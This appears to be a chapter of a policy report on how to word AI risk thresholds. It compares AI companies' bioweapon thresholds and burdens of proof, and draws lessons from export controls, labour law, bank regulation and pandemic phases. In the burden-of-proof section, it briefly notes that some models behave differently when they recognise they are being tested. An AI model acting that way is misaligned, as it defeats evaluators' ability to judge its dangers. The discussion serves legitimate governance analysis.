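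Any clause of this kind has to specify:

- the index or set of tasks, including the edition, and how the scores of old models change when new benchmarks join
- which models it covers, and whether they include unreleased ones and copies saved during training
- the baseline, as a fixed number in the same units as the score
- the size of the increase and the period over which the evaluator measures it
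- the dates of the tests, so that the result doesn't depend on when the company releases a model
- whether the cause of the acceleration matters and, if it does, what evidence would prove it
- the harness, the tools, the computing budget and the number of attempts
- what counts as cheating, and how to score it
- whether the measured score decides the matter or the evaluator must allow a margin for error
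- whether a month means working time or calendar time, and how skilled the people are who set the human times
- who runs the tests and who pays for them
- what replaces a test that has become too easy, and which limit applies until the replacement is ready

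## Broad wording: who decides whether the line has been crossed

The AI companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons settle very few of the points on that list. They describe a danger in general terms and leave someone, usually the company itself, to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. This caused little trouble while models were plainly too weak to help anyone build a weapon. Since 2025, the best models have come close enough to the thresholds that the meaning of words such as "significantly" matters.

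### Three descriptions of one danger

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for models that could help people of modest skill make a known weapon. Anterola and colleagues set the three texts side by side:

| | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Significantly help" them to make or obtain a weapon and use it, with potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated in the threshold |
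| OpenAI | "Novice" actors | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat | The tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | "Uplift" that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Reference scenarios |

Uplift is the improvement in what people can do when they have the model. Anterola and colleagues think the three companies mean roughly the same thing by it, but warn that the agreement is only in the words. Suppose a novice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a certain weapon without AI, and a 2 in 1,000 chance with a new model. Doubling the chance sounds significant, but a lawyer could deny that the model "enables" novices to do anything, because 998 in 1,000 would still fail. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the answer also depends on how many people try. If 50 novices try each year, the model adds an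 average of one success every 20 years. If each success would kill 10,000 people, the model adds 500 expected deaths a year, and reasonable people could disagree about whether this is "severe scale".

One remedy is to put a number in the text, as in the rewritten clause on AI research. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive such a number for biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too thin. They divide the making and use of a weapon into six stages. Existing tests mostly cover the first stage and part of the third, where the main obstacle is a lack of information. There is no agreed way to test whether AI helps with the later stages, which depend more on physical work and hands-on skill and could have the gravest consequences.

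As Karnofsky argued, a high score on existing tests means only that evaluators need harder ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports results from a virology test on which human experts averaged 22 percent. Opus 4.8 scored 47 percent and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent.

### Anthropic's trials with experts

Trials with people come closer to measuring how much a model helps. Anthropic has compared experts who had a model with experts who did not. It treated a doubling of results as a warning sign for its upper threshold, which concerns new and more destructive weapons. Claude Opus 4 raised results by a factor of 1.82, and Claude Opus 4.5 raised them by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.5 was below the threshold.

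Such trials are small, because few people have the right expertise, and a small trial cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. Suppose ten experts with the model average 60 points out of 100, and ten without it average 30.5. That is an uplift of 1.97. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the uplift runs from about 1.4 to 2.8. To tell 1.97 apart from 2 with the same spread of scores, Anthropic would need about 5,000 experts in each group. (These scores are invented, and the real trials may have been somewhat more or less noisy.)

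The measured uplift then fell for Claude Opus 4.6, although that model was stronger overall. The model may have been worse at helping experts, or the result may have changed because of different participants or chance. Either way, the trial was weak evidence for a decision that could affect millions of people. It was still better evidence than a quiz, and a company that stopped running such trials would know less.

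In February 2026 thezvi, an outside commentator, agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* with Anthropic's decision to release the model under its existing safeguards, but thought that the company's process was breaking down and was not on track to reach the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

### A threshold that many models had arguably met

Anthropic's upper threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In April 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.7 had not reached this threshold. But according to Anterola and colleagues, it acknowledged in the model's system card that, on a very literal reading, "many models already" gave significant help to people working on novel weapons. Anthropic said this reading did not match the risks its policy was about,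 and that it would probably revise the wording. It also found the lower threshold so loosely specified that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed it.

Anthropic was probably right about the threshold's purpose. A model that summarises 200 papers in an afternoon gives an expert team significant help in the everyday sense, and so does good laboratory software, but few people would want either to trigger the company's strictest safeguards. Still, someone who had read only the published policy couldn't have known that Anthropic was applying a narrower test. When the company found that its wording was broader than it intended, it chose the interpretation that let it release the model. Outsiders can criticise that choice mainly because Anthropic made it openly.

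By late May, Anthropic had replaced the wording:

| | Earlier threshold | Revised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Help required | "Significantly help" | Stand in for scarce expertise, so that a team could do the whole job from design to use without one of a few hundred leading specialists |
| Who gets the help | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
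| Severity of the weapon | Potential damage far beyond COVID-19 | Potential consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic describes the change as a clarification and believes that its arguments for clearing earlier models would work equally well under the new text. The new text is clearer, since biologists could debate whether a model can replace a leading specialist much more productively than whether its help is "significant".

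As well as clarifying the threshold, the change alters which cases it covers. It lowers the required severity of the weapon, which brings more cases in, and raises the required amount of help, which takes others out. Suppose a model would cut a weapons programme from five years to two, but the programme already employs the specialist it needs. Most people would call that significant help, but it might not count under the new wording because the model has not replaced anybody. Anthropic acknowledges in the same system card that it is uncertain how much Opus 4.8 could speed up people who already have the expertise.

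The fixed baseline is an improvement because, if evaluators compared each model only with the one before it, help could build up without any single step looking significant. Eight successive models that each raised a team's chance of success by 20 percent would together multiply it by 4.3. Comparing the eighth model with the tools of 2023 would show the whole increase.

#### How Anthropic applies the new text

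At Anthropic, subject experts write up the evidence and collect comments from colleagues. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decides whether the line has been crossed. For Opus 4.8, the company ran only automated tests of biological ability, without new trials or expert probing, because the model seemed no more capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already cleared Mythos Preview, citing its weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad ones.

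This saves a lot of work, and if a stronger model is safe in this respect, a weaker one probably is too. But an error about the stronger model carries over to every model that Anthropic clears by comparison with it. The weaknesses Anthropic cited in Mythos Preview are also matters of judgement. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview evaluations, notes that the model reached the top of many concrete tests, so Anthropic's conclusion involved judgement calls.

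Judgement can help when a test score is misleading. In a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by DNA suppliers, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. A trigger tied to that score would have treated Opus 4.8 as the more dangerous model, although it is the weaker one. Anthropic believes that the automated grader wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and the company doesn't use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its explanation is plausible, but a company that judges its own models could also give a plausible explanation to dismiss an inconvenient score. Only someone with access to the model's answers could check whether the explanation is right.

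In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, yet it judged the model below the upper threshold. Under the earlier wording, those two statements would have been hard to reconcile. Anthropic still introduced protective measures for both thresholds, according to the technology site gentic.news.

Anthropic made a similar choice for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. According to its model report (Anthropic, 2026), the company treated Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold and judged that it had not reached the upper one. It still gave the model broader safeguards than Opus 5 had, including limits on biology research abilities with both good and bad uses. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, released the same month, got only the safeguards of Opus 5.

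Anthropic tightened its safeguards without declaring that Opus 5.5 had crossed a line. This was cautious, and much better than waiting for certainty, but it makes the written threshold a poor guide to what the company will do. A biologist who loses access to a useful tool cannot look up the condition that triggered the restriction, and a competitor cannot tell when it should tighten its own safeguards.

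### Two burdens of proof

Much of this uncertainty would matter less if the thresholds stated what the company must do when it can't tell whether a model has crossed them. A drafter can require the company to act when the evidence shows that a model is dangerous, or to act unless the evidence rules the danger out.

The two lead to opposite decisions when the evidence is inconclusive, as it has been for both Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a stricter set of safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help covered by the company's lower threshold (*System card*, 2025). Later that year, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached its "High" threshold for biology, but treated the model as though it had. Anterola and colleagues report that it did the same for GPT-5.5 in April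 2026. If either company had waited for proof, it would have released its model without the extra safeguards.

The better option depends on how burdensome the response is. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous. As in the earlier example, a miss does 50 units of harm and a false alarm does 1.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting |
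|---|---|---|---|
| Filter dangerous biology questions | 1 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Halt all development | 20 | 18 | 5 |

A company should add the filter even though the model is probably harmless, but with the same doubts it should not halt development. Acting is worthwhile only if a false alarm would do less than about 5.6 units of harm. This would justify requiring stronger evidence for responses that do more harm when mistaken, but only if the danger stays the same. The upper thresholds concern worse disasters. If a miss does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm of not acting is 100 units, and even the halt becomes worthwhile.

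#### For requiring proof of danger

Proving that a model can't do something is very hard. Suppose 30 novices attempt a safe stand-in project like the one in Karnofsky's limit eval, with the model's help, and all 30 fail. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true success rate could still be about 10 percent. To rule out a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the company would need to test about 3,000 novices and see them all fail. Read strictly, a threshold that applies "unless ruled out" would therefore cover almost any capable model, and would no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

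False alarms also harm people who have done nothing wrong. A vaccine researcher whose questions resemble a weapon-maker's may lose an hour a day dealing with a filter. A finding of danger backed by clear evidence would also be easier to defend to customers, courts and other governments than a company's failure to rule danger out.

#### For requiring proof of safety

But the company holds nearly all the evidence and decides which tests to run. If it has to apply safeguards only when danger is shown, it gains by not looking very hard. Requiring safeguards unless danger is ruled out gives it a reason to run good tests, since passing them is how it avoids the safeguards. Tests also find only the abilities that testers think to look for, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

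gentic.news makes a related point about Anthropic's upper threshold. If nobody can measure the abilities that matter most, a rule that requires evidence of them will lean towards "not crossed", however dangerous the model is. The site proposes intermediate warning levels, which a company could reach on weaker evidence.

For safeguards that are cheap compared with the danger, the second option is clearly better. A drafter does need to define "ruled out", or the argument over "significantly" will simply move to another word. One way is to state beforehand what evidence would be enough:

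> The company must apply the safeguards in Annex B unless an evaluator chosen by the regulator runs a trial with at least 60 novices and none of them completes the stand-in project with the model's help.

Sixty failures with no successes would mean the true success rate is probably no higher than about 5 percent. That limit may be too high for a weapon that could kill millions, but readers can see how much doubt the text allows, and a legislature that wants less can fund a larger trial.

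### What "intolerable" means to the companies

The companies wrote many of these thresholds to keep a promise they made together at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The phrase doesn't specify who makes that judgment, and it leaves each company to decide how likely and how severe a disaster must be before the risk becomes intolerable.

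In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, examined how twelve companies used that freedom. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the people who make the decisions.

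Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Google DeepMind scored 20, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8. The median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Some do describe the harm they want to avoid:

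- xAI's figure for misuse is more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
- OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part.

OpenAI's monetary figure is more than 100 times xAI's. But the bigger omission is that none of the twelve companies states what probability of such a harm is acceptable, although any capable model has some chance of contributing to one. A framework that names only the size of the disaster is like a nuclear safety limit that forbids meltdowns without giving a permitted frequency, which leaves engineers to decide how thick to build the wall.

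The thresholds had the same weakness. Eight companies scored 10 percent or less for quantifying them, often because they relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". No company scored above 10 percent for setting measurable targets for its safeguards, such as a maximum acceptable success rate for attempts to bypass a filter.

Vague wording also makes commitments harder to enforce legally. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, but Stelling and colleagues observe that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company broke a promise to pause development "if appropriate". The company that writes the most exact promises runs the greatest legal risk, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

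#### Who checks the company's judgement

Few frameworks provide for an independent judge. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Only OpenAI and G42 described a process for outside verification that safeguards against misuse were good enough, and both left themselves free not to use it.

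xAI's experience shows why the power to amend matters too. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds for capabilities. Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version, published in August, left the thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues don't show that one caused the other. But an outside judge would have needed xAI's consent to hold it to the draft, and a company that can both rewrite a line and decide whether it has crossed it is hardly bound at all.

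#### How far to trust the scores

The scores measure only documents, so a company would score well for good promises even if it broke them, and careful staff would not make up for a short policy. Stelling and colleagues also graded whether a framework contains a process, without judging whether the process works, so a very lenient threshold could earn good marks for clarity.

The grading also required judgement. One researcher gave the initial scores for most criteria, another did so for governance, and two more reviewed the scores for consistency. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Other assessors rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5, while Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21. AI Lab Watch looked at more than the frameworks, which probably explains much of the difference.

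These doubts affect the ranking more than the general finding. A ten-point error would reorder the middle of the table, but it would not make 18 percent a good score. The criteria are deliberately demanding, however, and nuclear engineers had decades to meet theirs. The study graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, so the company's score does not reflect its later rewrite of the policy.

Even without a better test of biological ability, companies that want to keep broad thresholds could remove some of the guesswork. They could publish a figure for the risk they accept, let someone else decide doubtful cases, and keep old versions of the framework in force for models already in training.

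### Bans in the EU AI Act

Broad wording works differently when an authority interprets it for everyone. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans several AI practices. One ban covers systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This wording looks more precise than "significantly help".

It still left basic questions open. An employer might use software that judges staff's mood from the wording of their emails or from the rhythm of their typing. Both infer emotions at work, but the European Commission treats them differently in its guidelines on prohibited practices, published two days after the bans took effect. The Commission reads the ban as limited to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. The ban therefore covers software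 that analyses typing rhythm but not software that analyses only the text.

The Commission took that limit from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system; it does not appear in the ban itself. The reading is sensible, because otherwise the ban might cover a tool that flags angry emails, but it leaves out a way of monitoring workers that many of them would find just as intrusive. Someone else interpreting the Act could have reached the opposite conclusion.

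Another ban covers AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. No single test could define "materially" or "significant" for every product, from shopping assistants to companion chatbots. The guidelines explain the ban mainly through examples, much as the OECD post recommended for shrinking a grey area.

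The guidelines run to well over 100 pages, so the short text of Article 5 left much of the drafting for officials to do later. But they did it once for the whole EU, and the companies bound by the bans did not get to decide what the bans mean. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret Article 5. A company or worker who disagrees with the Commission's interpretation can challenge it before a judge with no commercial interest in the outcome.

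Because of the delay, companies spent months preparing for the bans without the final text of the guidelines, and then had to obey the bans for two days without it. A drafter who needs broad wording should try to have the first set of worked examples ready before the duty begins.

### Limits on government use

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department fell out over how the department could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic wanted to keep prohibiting their use for mass surveillance inside the United States and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

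Both positions involved broad wording, and the dispute was largely about who would interpret it. In practice, the government's own lawyers often decide what counts as "lawful" in a secret military programme, at least until a court hears the case. Under Anthropic's limits, a private company would have had some say over what counts as mass surveillance or as an autonomous weapon. A general could reasonably object to having to ask a supplier during a war, but a citizen could also reasonably object to letting the government, as the customer, judge itself.

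Alex Turner, who has since left Google DeepMind, drafted *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* with Google's government contracts in mind. It has two standards. One requires "appropriate human control" over each decision to use force against a target. The other forbids using AI on bulk data to build profiles of people investigators had no specific reason to suspect.

#### Following the purpose

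The strongest argument for broad wording comes from the first standard. A drafter who wanted a precise test might write that a human must approve every strike. Suppose a system proposes 1,800 targets in a day and three officers work ten hours each to approve them, which gives them one minute per target. They could satisfy the test by approving all 1,800 without making a real decision about any of them.

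Turner's draft would deal with this problem, which the literal test could not. It requires a person to form an independent judgement about each engagement, and a system fails if its speed, volume or complexity prevents genuine evaluation, even if somebody nominally approves each strike. Reviewers would consider the number of recommendations per officer, the time for each decision, the quality of the information and the design of the screen. Turner deliberately sets no minimum time, because thirty seconds may be enough to recognise a tank in an empty desert, while an hour may be too little to decide about a house in a crowded street.

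A ten-minute minimum would stop the one-minute approvals too, and an inspector could check it from a log. But it would also delay the easy decision about the tank, and a contractor could meet it by displaying each target for ten minutes. Broad wording has the greatest advantage over a precise rule when what matters, such as whether somebody is really thinking, has no good proxy.

#### Keeping the words from shrinking

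Turner expected Google's cloud business to push deals through any loophole, so he added several rules for interpreting the standards. Reviewers must interpret the first standard according to its purpose and treat ambiguous cases as covered. The text therefore specifies the burden of proof, unlike the biological thresholds in the table above.

He also closed one of the customer's favourite loopholes. An intelligence agency can say that it has not "collected" data until an analyst looks at it, or that it bought the data from a broker instead of gathering it. The draft covers any process that brings personal data into a system where the company's AI handles it, whatever the agency's own rules call that process.

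A rule that applies whenever there is doubt could easily cover too much. For example, software that translates an intercepted message might contribute to a strike a week later. The draft therefore lists exceptions, including logistics, defences against incoming missiles, and intelligence analysis that supports a human decision without replacing it. The general standard follows the purpose, and salespeople can use the exceptions to see which contracts they can sign without asking.

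Reviewers also need facts about how the AI is being used. For uses covered by either standard, the draft requires the government to run the AI on the company's cloud, where the company can monitor and suspend it. Otherwise, the company would have to apply the standards, however carefully worded, to operations it couldn't see.

#### The judge in Turner's draft

The company's chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body to decide whether a contract complies. Four members would come from the company's AI researchers, two would come from its public-sector business, and one would be an independent expert. They would normally have ten business days to review a sensitive contract, with a possible extension of ten more.

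That is more independent than leaving the decision to the sales team, but six of the seven judges would still work for the company that wants the contract. Legal privilege would protect their deliberations, so outsiders would usually learn little about their reasons. Turner accepted these terms to make the plan acceptable to the people who would have to adopt it.

The body could not block a contract. The chief executive could overrule it and sign, but the company would have to include the number of overrides in a yearly report to its AI employees. To change the body's mandate, management would have to give those employees 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings against the company's contracts. These rules would make it harder for the company to abandon its limits quietly, especially if its researchers were willing to resign over them.

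## Precise wording: avoidance, late triggers and false alarms

How well Turner's phrase "appropriate human control" works depends on the judgment of the people who apply it. A numerical threshold leaves them much less to decide, but everyone bound by it also knows exactly how far they can go. Governments have attached duties to such thresholds for decades, in export control, labour law, banking and public health. Some failed because people arranged to stay just under them. Others triggered the duty too late, or for something fairly harmless.

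### Chips designed to fit the rule

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and it planned to refuse most applications. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For example, a chip that did 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers would score 4,800.

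Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a data rate of exactly 600. By November 2022 Nvidia had a version for Chinese customers, the A800, with the same score and a data rate of 400. It later made a similar version of its newer H100, the H800, which scored more than three times the limit and still needed no licence. The slower connections were a handicap, because chips exchange data constantly when thousands of them train one model, but engineers could work around much of the problem. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months.

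A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data rate and required a licence for any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more. It also introduced performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92.

The bureau wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. Three chips that score 1,600 each can do roughly the work of one that scores 4,800. Under the density test, each of the three needs a licence if its area is less than about 270 square millimetres. A manufacturer can avoid this requirement by spreading the same circuits over a larger area, but larger chips cost more to make.

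According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800. But both chips also score above 4,800, so dropping the data-rate condition was enough to capture them. The density threshold mattered more for Nvidia's next redesign, the H20, which still avoided it with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The 2023 rule had a lower tier, in which exporters had to notify the bureau and wait up to 25 days for an answer. That tier started at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more, so the H20 fell just below it.

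| Chip | Score | Data rate (GB per second) | Density | Licence needed under 2022 rule | Licence needed under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 was slow at training models but good at running them, because its memory was faster than the H100's. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence after all. Three months later it said it would grant the licences. In January 2026 the bureau agreed to consider applications for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which scores nearly seven times as much as the H20, fell within those limits. The 2023 thresholds still determined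 which chips needed a licence, but for many chips the outcome now depended on officials' judgement.

#### What a drafter could have noticed

The weakness of the 2022 rule is easy to find by looking for the cheapest change to an existing product that would escape it. A chip had to meet both conditions to be covered, so Nvidia needed to fall short on only one, and the A100's data rate was already exactly at the threshold. California's SB 53 has the same structure, with paired compute and revenue thresholds.

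The bureau consulted its technical advisory committees in 2022 but did not ask the public for comments before the rule took effect. It later argued that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and equipment. That is a fair reason not to publish a draft, but a drafter in a hurry can still hire a few chip designers, require them to keep the draft secret, and give them two weeks to look for ways around its wording.

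The score was also less precise than it looked. Companies told the bureau that they could calculate it in several ways, and the bureau agreed that people following its technical notes did not all get the same answer. It rewrote the notes in 2023.

Chinese companies also avoided the licence requirement with existing chips, which they bought through foreign subsidiaries and ran in data centres outside China. The bureau responded by extending the requirement to more countries. One commenter pointed out that a Chinese company could instead rent computing power abroad. The bureau shared this concern but had no rule ready, and asked for suggestions. Another commenter warned that a customer could buy a computer below the bureau's threshold for supercomputers and quietly enlarge it later. An AI red line that applies only when a company releases a model has a similar gap, because users can connect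 the model to better tools afterwards.

### French companies with 49 employees

A handful of chips can't show how common such avoidance is or what it costs. French companies provide a much bigger sample, because many legal duties begin when a company reaches 50 employees. It must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee, and share profits with its staff. Large rounds of dismissals also become more expensive.

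*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garricano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) reports a large cluster of firms with 49 employees and far fewer with 50 in French tax data for 1995 to 2007. About 12 percent of firms at 49 stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4 percent at 47 and 2 percent at 52. Firms just below the threshold were also unusually productive for their size, which suggests that some would have grown without the threshold.

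Garicano and colleagues estimated from the distribution of firm sizes that the duties are equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour, minus a fixed saving for each regulated firm. Hiring the fiftieth worker therefore costs a firm about a fifth of an average wage a year on top of that worker's pay, and at 200 employees the duties cost about 3.7 average wages a year. In the model, firms that would otherwise have had slightly more than 50 employees stay at 49. The estimated total loss is 3.4 percent of GDP, mainly through unemployment, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

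Those totals are far from settled. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) studies the same threshold and estimates the cost at about one year's average salary, paid once, plus a payroll tax of only 0.04 percent. For a firm with 200 employees, that tax is less than a tenth of one average salary a year. Gourio and Roys fitted their model to the jump in the number of firms around 50 employees. Garicano and colleagues relied mostly on a shortage of firms at every size above 50, which is harder to attribute to one law.

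#### Firms that only said they had 49

The tax data record the number of employees that each company declares. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated the number from payroll records, using the same definition, and the cluster of firms at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than they had rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent around the threshold. Firms with 50 employees or slightly more were especially likely to declare exactly 49.

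Companies risked little by leaving people out, because a wrong headcount on a tax return brought no penalty, whereas an error in the payroll records could bring a fine for every line. Leaving people out was also effective, because unions and staff usually had only the declared figure to rely on. The share of companies with a works council jumped from about 25 percent to 60 percent once the declared workforce passed 49.

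Garicano and colleagues also checked their results against payroll data and found a weaker cluster but similar costs. Askenazy and colleagues matched the definition of the workforce more closely, so they are probably right that much of the cluster came from false reporting. This undermines the higher cost estimates, which assume that every firm above 50 employees obeyed the rules, though the rules may still have had a real effect on larger firms.

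A developer that reports its own training compute can misreport it, much as a French employer can on a tax return. To make this harder, a drafter can take the figure from records that the company keeps for another purpose and would be penalized for falsifying, such as invoices for chips or electricity. Researchers could detect the cheating in France because they could compare many thousands of firms. With only a few dozen frontier models, no cluster would be visible just under the threshold, so an inspector would have to examine each training run that ended there.

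How tempted a developer is to avoid a threshold depends on what crossing it triggers. A rich developer would be unlikely to shrink a billion-dollar training run to avoid publishing a safety report. But MIRI's proposed ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would give the same developer a strong reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^23, or to claim falsely that it had.

### Bank capital ratios

US banking law uses numerical thresholds to force regulators to act. Regulators were slow to deal with failing banks in the 1980s, so in 1991 Congress required them to sort banks into five categories by capital, which is roughly what would be left for the owners if a bank sold everything and paid its debts. As a bank's capital falls, regulators must take increasingly severe steps, which the law calls prompt corrective action.

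The financial crisis that began in 2007 was its first serious test. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in *Bank Regulation* (2011). More than 300 banks had failed, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. Every bank that failed after going through prompt corrective action for low capital caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that never went through it.

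The capital ratio usually moved long after the trouble had started. More than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, on average for more than a year before they failed. Regulators often took no enforcement action in that time, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or its capital reached the trigger.

A simplified example shows why capital lags behind a bank's loan problems. A bank has $100 million in loans and $10 million in capital, a healthy ratio of 10 percent. In spring, borrowers stop paying on $20 million of the loans. The bank hopes they will recover and writes off nothing until December, when it accepts a loss of $9 million. Its capital falls to $1 million and its ratio to about 1 percent, below the 2 percent at which regulators must generally close a bank within 90 days. A trigger based on missed payments would have gone off in spring.

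The regulators seem to have followed the law's capital rules. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) reported that they had implemented prompt corrective action appropriately. It attributed the disappointing results to the inherent limits of a capital-based framework and the speed of the downturn.

#### A warning from 1991

GAO had told Congress about this weakness before the law passed. In March 1991 its *Bank Supervision*, a testimony on bank enforcement, reported that capital difficulties mainly resulted from earlier problems with assets, earnings or management, and urged tripwires tied to specific unsafe practices. The law included standards for such matters but let regulators decide whether to act on them, whereas the capital ratios required action.

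In 2011 GAO tested other indicators and found that measures of bad loans and of ready cash were important predictors of bank failure, and were better at identifying the banks that failed without ever going through prompt corrective action. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers. Of the 29 experts it surveyed, 23 wanted to modify the system. They most favoured building each bank's risk profile into the categories, raising the required ratios and adding a second trigger, but warned that whether any of these worked would depend on the details.

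Regulators considered adding triggers based on signs other than capital but did not add them. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank both had strong capital in 2022, according to GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures, Here's Our Roadmap*, and both failed in March 2023. GAO then asked Congress to consider requiring triggers based on other signs, such as interest-rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management.

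These two failures also show the risk of relying on judgement instead of a rule. GAO found in its preliminary review that supervisors had downgraded Silicon Valley Bank in June 2022 and started work on an enforcement action in August, but had not finished it when the bank collapsed seven months later. Signature's supervisor did not downgrade it substantially until the day before it failed. Supervisors saw the problems early but used their discretion slowly, and the rule that would have forced them to act was tied to the wrong measure.

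A drafter can check whether a proposed trigger is too late by working out when it would have gone off in past disasters. If the response could no longer have helped by then, the drafter needs an earlier sign, even a rougher one. There have been few AI disasters, but a drafter can also test the trigger on near misses or on a written scenario that gives a date for each step.

### Pandemic phases

Earlier signs are usually less reliable. A bank with many late payers may recover, and a regulator that acted on every such bank would restrict some sound ones. The World Health Organization (WHO) had a trigger that worked early, but it caused difficulty in 2009 because it did not measure how severe the danger was.

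WHO's influenza plan had six phases, based on how far a new virus had spread. The highest, phase 6, required sustained outbreaks in the general population of at least two countries in one WHO region and at least one country in another. The H1N1 "swine flu" virus met that condition within about two months of its discovery, and WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June 2009. In the same announcement, its director-general, Margaret Chan, said she expected the pandemic to be of moderate severity.

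Many governments had prepared for a much deadlier pandemic, and some had vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people. The phases only partly explain that surplus, since France had planned for two doses per person and many people refused the vaccine. But a government that had tied its plan to the phase had no official signal to do less.

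An independent committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed WHO's performance and reported in May 2011. It found no evidence for some critics' allegation that commercial interests had influenced the declaration. It found the phases needlessly complex and criticised the lack of a consistent, understandable measure of severity. The committee recommended simpler phases and better ways of assessing severity.

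WHO replaced the six phases in 2013 with four broader ones: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. It also separated the phases from national action, so that each country would base its response on its own risk assessment. In September 2025 an amendment to the International Health Regulations added a new legal category, the "pandemic emergency". A disease qualifies only if, besides spreading widely, it is overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. These criteria match the danger much more closely, but officials could easily disagree about what is "substantial".

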